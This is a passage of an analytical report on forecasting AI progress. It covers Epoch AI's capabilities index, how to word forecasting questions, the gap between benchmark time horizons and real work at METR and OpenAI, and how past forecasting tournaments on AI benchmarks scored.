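Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with changing tests by estimating how hard each one is. Epoch AI assumes that each model m has an ability C and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α, and that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the logistic function of α(C − D). When ability equals difficulty, the score is 50%. A large slope means the questions are about equally hard, so scores rise from low to high over a narrow range of ability. The table uses a slope of 1 for an old test of difficulty 0 and a new test of difficulty 3.

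| Model's ability | Score on the old test | Gain | Score on the new test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | | 12% | |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points | 27% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points | 50% | 23 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points | 73% | 23 points |
| 5 | 99% | 1 point | 88% | 15 points |

Ability rises by the same amount in every row, but progress appears to be dying out on the old test and speeding up on the new one. Both tests are accurate, and the scores flatten or climb steeply because of how hard each test is relative to the models' ability.

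The calculation works only if some models have scores on both tests. Suppose one model scores 73% on the old test and a different model scores 50% on the new one. The first has ability 1, and the second has an ability equal to the new test's difficulty, which could be anything. If a third model scores 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one, its ability is 2, the new test's difficulty must be 3, and so the second model's ability is 3. Epoch AI leaves out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks for this reason. Its published analysis used 1,324 scores to fit 179 models and 38 benchmarks, covering about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

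The scale for ability and difficulty is arbitrary, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Models can then be compared by the difference between their abilities, but not by the ratio. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, but calling GPT-5 66% more capable would be a mistake, because a different choice of zero would change the percentage. It is safer to use the gap of 1.05 as a unit and express the difference between two other models as a multiple of it.

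The difficulty of a new test is also hard to estimate while nearly every model fails it. On a test of 48 questions with slope 1, a model that gets one question right appears to be 3.9 units below the test's difficulty, and one that gets two right appears to be 3.1 units below. One lucky answer can therefore shift the estimate by more than a year of frontier progress. Epoch AI thinks its difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because it has few results from models that do well on them.

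Errors in the tests directly affect the index because the basic formula, like the ordinary logit scale, doesn't adjust for guessing or broken questions. SWE-bench Verified and the old FrontierMath were both among the 38 benchmarks. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also double its weight without adding any questions. A single number also doesn't show specialisation. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. If designers add more programming tests, the index will favour developers who train their models for programming.

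Epoch AI also used simulated data to test whether the method can detect a change in the rate of progress. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months. But when the simulated rate never changed, it still falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. An acceleration detected by the index is therefore a reason to look at other evidence, but not enough on its own to change a forecast.

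### Wording a question that survives a change

A good estimate of ability doesn't help if the question refers to a test that no longer exists. Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, has asked since 2020 when the first "weakly general" AI system will arrive. A single system must pass a Turing test like the one used for the Loebner Prize, a contest that has since ended, and solve at least 90% of a set of puzzles like WinoGrande's. It must also do well on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training, and learn to explore an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, within 100 hours of play. These were sensible signs of generality in 2020, but today's leading models train on so much of the internet that they have almost certainly seen more than ten SAT exams. The forecast date therefore depends partly on whether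 anyone will build and test a system that fits the rules.

A survey asked forecasters what level OpenAI's models would reach in one of the risk categories in the company's safety rules. OpenAI then removed the category, so the organisers had to void the question.

Naming the version in the question prevents many such disputes. GPT-5 has a time horizon of 2 hours and 18 minutes on METR's original tasks and 3 hours and 34 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1, so the answer to "Does GPT-5 have a time horizon of more than three hours?" depends on the version. If the question leaves the version open, the forecaster has to predict what the testers will do as well as what models can do. For example, a forecaster in 2025 might have been asked whether a model would pass 70% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. If the chance was zero on the faulty set and 60% on a corrected one, and there was an even chance of a correction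 in time, the right forecast was 30%.

The question should also specify the harness, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, along with who runs the test, the number of attempts and the budget. OpenAI tested o3 on FrontierMath with a different harness from Epoch AI's, and possibly on a different set of 180 problems rather than the 290 that Epoch AI used.

Question writers should be equally careful about dates, because a model's release, its testing and the publication of its score can be months apart. ForecastBench waits 50 days before listing a new model, so a model released in late November can't count towards a question about its year-end list. The question should also specify whether later corrections, such as METR's in March, count.

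The fallback applies if the test changes anyway. For a small correction, it is usually best to accept the corrected score. For a larger one, the organisers can keep using the old version if someone still runs it, or convert scores between versions using models tested on both. Voiding the question should be the last resort, because it tends to make forecasters who expected little change look better than they were. Testers tend to retire a benchmark once models score near the maximum, so the voided questions will often be those on which progress was fast.

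Even a carefully specified test leaves forecasters with details to settle. Epoch AI (2026) tests models on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving each model one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A forecaster could ask how many of the problems models will have solved in these official runs by the end of 2027. By then, some models will have been trained on solutions published in the meantime, so the forecaster has to decide whether a problem still counts if its solution appeared before the model's training data ended. The forecaster also has to decide whether to fix the budget in dollars or in computation, since $300 will probably buy more computation in 2027. A fixed dollar budget measures what a customer can get for the price, while a fixed amount of computation comes closer to measuring the model.

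## What a benchmark trend says about real work

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about what AI systems will do at work. Most benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can mark. According to Lee, office tasks often depend on one another and involve other people, their goals change halfway through, and colleagues disagree about whether the result is good. If models improve more slowly at such work, forecasters who extend the trend in benchmark scores will expect them to be useful sooner than they are.

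In late 2026, METR, Epoch AI and OpenAI all published evidence on how benchmark trends relate to real work. Models clearly do worse at real work than on benchmarks, but it is harder to tell whether they are also improving more slowly at it.

### Tasks without an answer key

Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements on 20 November. According to the press account given earlier, the best time horizons were about a working week. METR's older tasks were too short to measure horizons of that length. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that it thinks would take people far longer, and some that are more open-ended.

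Models did worse when a task called for judgement. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's researchers considered useful. They also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR chose tasks like these because they bear on whether AI can automate AI research, much of which is deciding what to test and noticing bad arguments.

Reinforcement learning probably explains the difference. A program can check thousands of times a day whether code runs or a sum is right, but nobody can check that quickly whether a research direction was worth choosing. Developers have therefore made the fastest progress on work that is quick to check. Benchmarks are also easiest to build for such work, so they tend to sample the tasks on which models are improving fastest.

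A result of zero is hard to forecast from because it gives no trend to extend, and a model close to a useful design scores the same as one that is nowhere near. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told MIT Technology Review that he welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

### When the employer is the judge

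*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a trial of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI publishes that index, so it had no obvious reason to want this result. The index may still rank the models correctly, since all six could be below the standard but in the right order. But a forecaster can't assume that the top-ranked model is ready to take over a researcher's work. A single pass mark is also a poor measure of the pace of progress, because a model that improved from hopeless to nearly adequate would fail both times.

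The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, instead measures the percentage of freelance projects that an AI system completes acceptably. The projects come from fields such as product design, game development and data analysis, and a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the work. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that the best system at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.8%. When the index launched, GPT-5 already had a time horizon of more than two hours.

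Even in programming, an AI's measured success depends a good deal on who judges its work. According to METR's *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent AI agents' repairs that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified. (An agent is an AI system that uses tools to work through a task by itself.) At that rate, a model that scores 80% would have written acceptable repairs for only about 40% of the problems. METR's conclusion is about agents that get no human feedback. A programmer whose repair is rejected usually gets comments and another try, so the share of repairs that can eventually be made acceptable is probably higher.

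A forecaster can still use the benchmark to track progress reliably if a discount of this kind stays the same. If maintainers always rejected half, the acceptable share would rise in proportion to the score.

### What agents finish at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its researchers give to coding agents. The Russian technology site iXBT summarises the November edition in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%.

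The rates varied widely with the kind of work:

| Kind of task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring the training of models | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that the success rates depend on the tasks as well as the models, because employees may have delegated different tasks as the models improved. This could bias the trend in either direction. The success rate will rise if employees learn what agents are good at and give them more of it, and fall if employees come to trust agents and give them harder jobs.

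The researchers changed how they used agents. The agents' combined working time rose from 4 hours to about 46 hours per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of computation a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Someone who runs four agents at once probably delegates different work from someone who runs one.

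Researchers value the agents highly despite the failures. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep access to the agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team's members or 30% of its computing power. Yet the staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and thought they were better than the models at choosing what to work on. METR's results on tasks that require a lot of judgement suggest the models have the same weakness.

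### Naam's comparison

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published the same day as METR's update, compares benchmark forecasts with work inside OpenAI and Google, which had released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. At an 80% success rate, he puts the time horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company reports because he allowed for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

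Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index to find what benchmarks would predict. Among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index, so a newer model's index score gives an estimate of its horizon. These estimates are roughly nine hours and six hours, which are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. By the same comparison, *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates its own development, was too high by a factor of more than 100. Naam acknowledges that *AI 2027* had warned of a gap between benchmark times and real ones.

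An error in the index is unlikely to explain much of the gap. An estimate five points too high would only double the predicted horizon, and the gap would still be about 16-fold.

How well the people being timed know the code matters more. METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as what a new employee or freelancer with little or no knowledge of the project could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the code may be much faster, and Naam says the difference was thought to be as much as tenfold. If OpenAI's times are for people who know its code well, a 16-minute task there could take one of METR's testers up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to about threefold, so most of the original gap would come from timing people who know the code to different degrees.

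Impossible tasks also strongly affect the measured horizon because Naam chose an 80% success rate. Suppose no one can complete a certain share of the requests, and the horizon formula, with the slope of 0.7 used earlier, describes the rest. Counting the impossible requests as failures shortens the measured horizons as follows.

| Share of requests that are impossible | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
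|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% shorter | 25% shorter |
| 10% | 20% shorter | 50% shorter |
| 15% | 30% shorter | 75% shorter |
| 20% | 40% shorter | falls to zero |

If 20% of requests are impossible, even a perfect agent's success rate can only approach 80%. Naam was therefore right to adjust for such requests, but the result depends heavily on the size of the adjustment. A company that estimated its impossible share at 10% when it was really 15% would, even after adjusting, report an 80% horizon half as long as the true one.

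### Five doublings, or a slower trend

Suppose Naam's 33-fold gap is correct and stays constant. A factor of 33 is about five doublings (2⁵ = 32), which would take 20 months at four months each. Agents would then be able to do at work in July 2028 what they could do in November 2026 according to the benchmark-based estimates. That is a long delay for a company making plans, but the trend would still be a good guide if the forecaster moved its dates 20 months later.

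A widening gap is worse, because no single shift can correct the dates. If horizons double every a months on benchmarks and every c months at work, with c longer than a, the gap itself doubles every

ac / (c − a) months

If benchmark horizons double every four months and work horizons every five, the ratio between them doubles every 20 months. If work horizons stopped growing, the ratio would double every four months, and the benchmark trend would not apply to real work.

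Naam argues that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. Google's data cover only one period, so they can't show whether the gap is changing.

OpenAI's four success rates allow a rough check over a longer time. Take the typical task in each group to be 2 hours and 50 minutes or 5 hours and 40 minutes long (the geometric midpoints), and treat the later rates as October's. With two points for each month, the horizon formula then gives these results:

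| | March | October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

At the benchmark trend's rate of doubling every four months, a time horizon grows 3.4-fold in seven months. The 50% horizon at OpenAI nearly kept up with that, while the 80% horizon fell far behind. Both horizons come from the same four percentages. The odds of success rose more on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. As a result, the curve's 50% point moved a long way and its 80% point hardly moved.

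The 80% result is also very fragile, because it depends on extending the curve down from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. If the October rate for the shorter group had been 45% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would be 12 minutes, and it would not have grown since March. At 47%, it would be 21 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between about 2 hours and 2 hours 25 minutes. (The match with Naam's 16 minutes is partly luck, since he adjusted his figure and this calculation has no adjustment.)

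At a 50% success rate, most of the benchmark progress carried over to real work, at least in this company and over these seven months. Even so, the gap between benchmarks and work seems to have widened a little at 50%, and Naam may well be right that it is widening fast at 80%. The change in what researchers delegate could have skewed these results somewhat in either direction, and OpenAI also updated its method for the November edition.

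How a forecaster should use these results depends on which success rate matters. At five months per doubling, agents would complete half of OpenAI's eight-hour tasks by about July 2027. Completing 80% of them requires 4.9 more doublings from 16 minutes, which would take 20 months at the benchmark pace, about two years at five months per doubling, and nearly eight years at 19 months per doubling. The last figure deserves little weight, but OpenAI's four rates don't rule it out.

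METR found that time horizons in other fields differed greatly in level but grew in a similar way, which is a precedent for a constant gap between benchmarks and real work. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. However, the results from other fields also came from benchmarks, so they don't show that messier work follows the same pattern.

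### Witkin on the tasks and the testers

Witkin thinks we can infer almost nothing about real work from METR's chart. He starts with METR's own list of ways its tasks are unusual. A program can score every task. The agent doesn't deal with other agents, seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and is seldom punished for a single mistake. The environment mostly stays the same until the agent acts.

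Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 such features, which they called messiness factors. On the messier half, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result. METR acknowledges that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test. But the 30% figure is from March 2025, when the best model had a horizon of about an hour, so while it is good evidence that messiness lowers success, it is weak evidence about how quickly success on messy tasks has risen since.

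Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About 34% of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, have public solutions. He could trace 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR used. Eleven of those 35 had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. Memorised answers raise a model's horizon, and they make the trend steeper if newer models have memorised more of them.

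His strongest criticism concerns the people whose times define the scale. The HCAST team recruited 140 engineers, mainly through the professional networks of METR's employees. METR paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they earned more if they worked slowly. It used 286 of their successful attempts on 97 tasks, about three per task.

METR also paid bonuses for speed, which makes the hourly pay less of a problem. The fastest person to complete a task received a bonus of their full hourly rate multiplied by the average time all the testers spent on it. On a task that took four hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour would get $400 for being fastest, as much as for four more hours of work. With only about three people per task, each had a fair chance of winning the bonus. Someone who had fallen behind would still have had little reason to hurry.

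METR says that its times are probably longer than an expert who knows the project would need, though it attributes this to a lack of context rather than to pay. A uniform error would not change the doubling time. Witkin's criticisms therefore give good reason to doubt that a model can do "a week's work", but much less reason to doubt that models are improving quickly. OpenAI's researchers also saw success rates roughly double in seven months on work that METR did not help choose.

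### Marcus on reliability

Marcus objects that a time horizon at 50% success "does not address reliable performance". In response to this kind of criticism, METR says that its 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and that it expects horizons at higher success rates to grow similarly. It doesn't report a 99% horizon, partly because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

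OpenAI's figures support Marcus's objection more strongly than METR's own data did. If the 50% and 80% horizons have diverged at work, as the rough calculation suggests, a forecaster can't convert one into the other with a fixed delay. But OpenAI's researchers use thousands of dollars' worth of computation a day on agents that fail at most tasks of more than two hours. Agents that succeed less than half the time are evidently worth paying for when an expert can tell which results to keep.

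Marcus also doubts that the gains will spread beyond software. He thinks many of them come from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checking, which work best in programming and mathematics. He also points out that a software engineer may oversee projects lasting months or years, not just a day or two. METR's results on judgement are consistent with his view. But developers may find ways to train models on such work, so the results don't show that models will remain unable to do it.

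Marcus predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index. A score just below that limit would have been nearly eight times the best score at the index's launch, so his forecast left room for fast progress on paid work, even though he denied that AI was about to replace many workers.

### Timing people who use AI

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring how much faster people work when they use a better model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

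Everyone in the pilot had the same task, so a change in what people choose to delegate can't explain the result, though it could at OpenAI. The pilot is also better evidence than employees' own estimates. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave very little weight to the informal polls of Anthropic's staff mentioned earlier, partly because people had put little effort into their answers.

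The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working without AI. A script's running time is also easy to measure, so the task is as clean as those in METR's benchmark. A trial in which people have to judge the results, repeated with each new generation of models, would give forecasters better evidence of whether progress on tests carries over to work.

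## How past forecasts of AI progress scored

Since 2016, researchers have repeatedly collected dated forecasts of AI progress and checked them later. Forecasters mostly underestimated progress on benchmark scores, by wide margins in 2021 and 2022 and by less in 2025. They overestimated several other measures, including public concern about AI and the number of papers published.

### Competition mathematics and exam questions

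In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of what the best scores on four benchmarks would be at the end of June in each of the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and each question had a prize pool of $5,000. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first-year forecasts with the results. On MATH, the set of competition problems, the best score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecast distributions. The forecasters did better on the other two benchmarks. Their forecasts were slightly too low for recognising what happens in videos and slightly too high for classifying images altered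 to fool the model.

The MATH result came from a single system, Google's Minerva, and appeared on the day the question closed. Until then the record was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast would have been nearly six points too high. Earlier MATH scores showed no trend toward 50%, but few systems had attempted the test, and the forecasters' mistake was to give a jump of that size almost no chance. One reader of Steinhardt's post noted that the best score on the language test LAMBADA had made a similar jump, from 7.3% to 49%, within a year of the test's publication.

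Hypermind's software contributed to the error by limiting how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought this might have pushed the MMLU result outside his range, but he was 90% sure that the MATH result would have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a forecast made without that limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance of a score above 50.3% even in 2026, four years later.

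Steinhardt's follow-up, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), reports that the best scores by June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters had again been far too low on MMLU, with a median forecast in July 2022 of 72.5% for June 2023. Steinhardt had estimated that combining two existing systems, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already give 74.2%. This mistake is harder to excuse than the one on MATH, because the evidence was public.

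This time Steinhardt had also published his own forecasts. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither surprised him. The crowd on Metaculus did slightly better. Two results are too few to show much skill, but he had also published his reasons. He expected larger models to bring most of the gain on MMLU, and they did. On MATH he named most of the sources of improvement but forgot that developers would also train larger models on more data.

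### Four surprises or one

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate, weapons and pandemics and tried to change each other's minds. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to four results in AI. QuALITY is a test of reading long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for secondary-school students.

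| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results were not independent, because general progress in language models contributed to all of them. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000. If the results could only occur together, the chance of all four could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest figure in the column. For the experts, the same two calculations give 1 in 500 and 8.6%. Both groups expected too little progress, but the four results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

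The participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The median forecasts for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air were 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Across all the questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, because the superforecasters' larger errors on AI were a small part of the total.

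Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did not beat the trend rule. It probably beat the no-change rule, though the evidence for this is weak. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events and quantities that change slowly. Scores on MATH and MMLU were changing quickly, so these results don't support a no-change forecast for AI benchmarks.

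### Measures other than benchmark scores

In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions from Metaculus. The set became known as the AI Progress Tournament, and 69 of the questions had clear answers by June 2023. Overall, forecasters were as likely to predict too much progress as too little, because two biases cancelled out. They underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of new papers. They also seemed to overestimate economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but that difference could have been chance.

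One interpretation is that AI improves quickly on tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind. Open Philanthropy's analyst found this plausible but doubted that some of the questions measured AI progress at all. Several concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest lacked the graphics chips used to train AI. Another measure, the number of papers in a six-month period, may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT, so they cover little of the recent boom.

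The forecasts were only a little better than spreading probability evenly over the whole range. Metaculus gives an even spread a score of 0, and the forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions of this kind. The crowd's overestimates were usually large. Results fell below the 10th percentile of its distribution more often than between the 10th and the 50th, though well-calibrated forecasts would have four times as many results in the second range. A smaller Metaculus series from 2019 and 2020, which drew on top forecasters and AI safety experts, scored much better, at 1.77, and showed no bias, but its questions may have been easier.

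A good average score can show little about forecasting skill, as an earlier tournament illustrates. *Metaculus* and the AI Index, a project that tracks AI data, collected 2,700 predictions between December 2018 and December 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports an average Brier score of 0.146 on the questions answered by then, which is better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. But if about 18% of the events happened, a forecaster who knew only that share could also have scored about 0.146 by predicting 18% for every question.

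### The 2025 survey

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI published the results in an analysis written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Cybench consists of computer-security contest tasks, and OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer. On RE-Bench, the set of machine-learning research problems, a score of 1 is the level set by human experts. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

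| Question | Starting value given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

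On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecasts missed by 10 percentage points on average. Predicting no change from the starting values would have missed by 40. During the survey, OpenAI announced much higher scores for its model o3 on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. A no-change forecast that started from those scores would still have missed by 30.

The two closest forecasts were partly lucky. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was about 30 points too low among people who answered before OpenAI announced o3, and about 10 points too high among people who answered afterwards. The 40% forecast is the median of the two groups together. The 40.7% result also comes from the version of the test in which Epoch AI later found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. If no model could score on those problems, 40.7% corresponds to about 61% on the sound ones, so a 40%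 forecast for a sound test would have been about 20 points too low. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven problems and comes from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI notes that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher.

The OSWorld result is also uncertain. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% and later raised the figure to 72.6%, which doubled the forecast's error. The test's organisers had changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the final models' scores come from a somewhat different test from the one the forecasters had in mind.

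Some respondents gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges contained it. This is limited evidence that respondents were well calibrated, because there were only five results and fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable range. On revenue, 58% of the ranges contained the result.

Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. They gave 60% for computer security and 65% for a model's ability to act on its own, and both ratings rose. They gave 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI then replaced its rating system, and AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) said the weapons question would have no clear answer. Epoch AI later counted it as a yes, since GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old standard. Whether these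 forecasts look good depends on that decision, because the Brier score is 0.26 with the question included, slightly worse than always predicting 50%, and 0.14 without it.

### Where the errors came from

An outdated starting value explains about half of the error on Cybench. The AI Digest had given forecasters a best score of 35%, unaware that the American government's AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median forecast was 62%, a gain of 27 points. Adding the same gain to 45% gives 72%, or 71% if the gain is calculated on the logit scale. Both figures are about 10 points below the actual result, while the median forecast was about 20 points below it.

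The rest of the error had at least two causes. Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found that many had ignored the trend and said only that the test seemed hard. Others expected developers to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts attention from regulators. Their reasoning was sensible, but developers published the high scores anyway. A forecast of the best published score depends on what developers choose to publish as well as on what their models can do.

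The revenue forecast was only about half the actual figure, and two errors contributed almost equally. First, the starting value of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the correct total for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Second, the median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, but revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even from the correct starting value, the forecast growth would have given $22 billion, compared with the actual $30.4 billion.

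Ignoring the trend does not explain this second part. According to the figures the AI Digest supplied, OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, which is also a factor of 3.4 a year. The evidence supported extending that growth, but growth then sped up.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. The forecasters argued that developers worked hard on this test, that reasoning models suited it, and that scores usually climb quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI agreed with all three arguments and found it puzzling that scores stopped near 80%. It doubted that faulty questions were responsible, citing an error rate of 5–10%. But OpenAI's audit found serious faults in at least 16% of the problems, which suggests that faulty questions did hold scores down. Many forecasters chose values near 90%, which they thought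 was the ceiling, but the ceiling for a model that had not seen the answers was probably closer to 84%.

Respondents also reacted too strongly to a single new result on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's analyst says he did the same after o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25% in about a month. He expected a score well above 50% by the end of 2025 and thought even 75% was reasonable. Part of the jump came from a difference between testers. OpenAI reported the 25% figure itself, but the highest score in Epoch AI's tests, which decided the forecasting question, was 18.7%.

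### The expert panel's recent forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In late 2025 it asked them about LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

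The test is too small to support a strong conclusion. A reader pointed out that it had only 15 problems in this category, so 33% means five solved problems and 14% means about two. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% could have a true success rate anywhere between about 12% and 62%. Before GPT-5.2, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the number solved by any model. The experts' forecast was still too low, since the question will resolve at 33% or higher, but they may have misjudged AI ability by less than the scores suggest.

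In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest measured by then was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If the experts' median is right, the record will rise by only about 18 minutes in the rest of the year.

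Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and 31 December requires doubling about every 216 days. METR's January table gave doubling times of 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023, and METR has found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates. At the 131-day rate, 1.5 hours would grow to nearly six hours by the end of the year. The panel's forecasts therefore implied slightly slower growth than even the long-run trend, although most of the evidence at the time pointed to faster growth.

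Forecasters who followed the trend closely also underestimated progress in early 2026. Cotra had raised her median forecast for the 50% horizon above the long-run trend, to 24 hours. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), she writes that by early March this already seemed clearly too low. However, the horizon of one working week that the press later reported was close to her 80th percentile, and one result in five should be at least that high.

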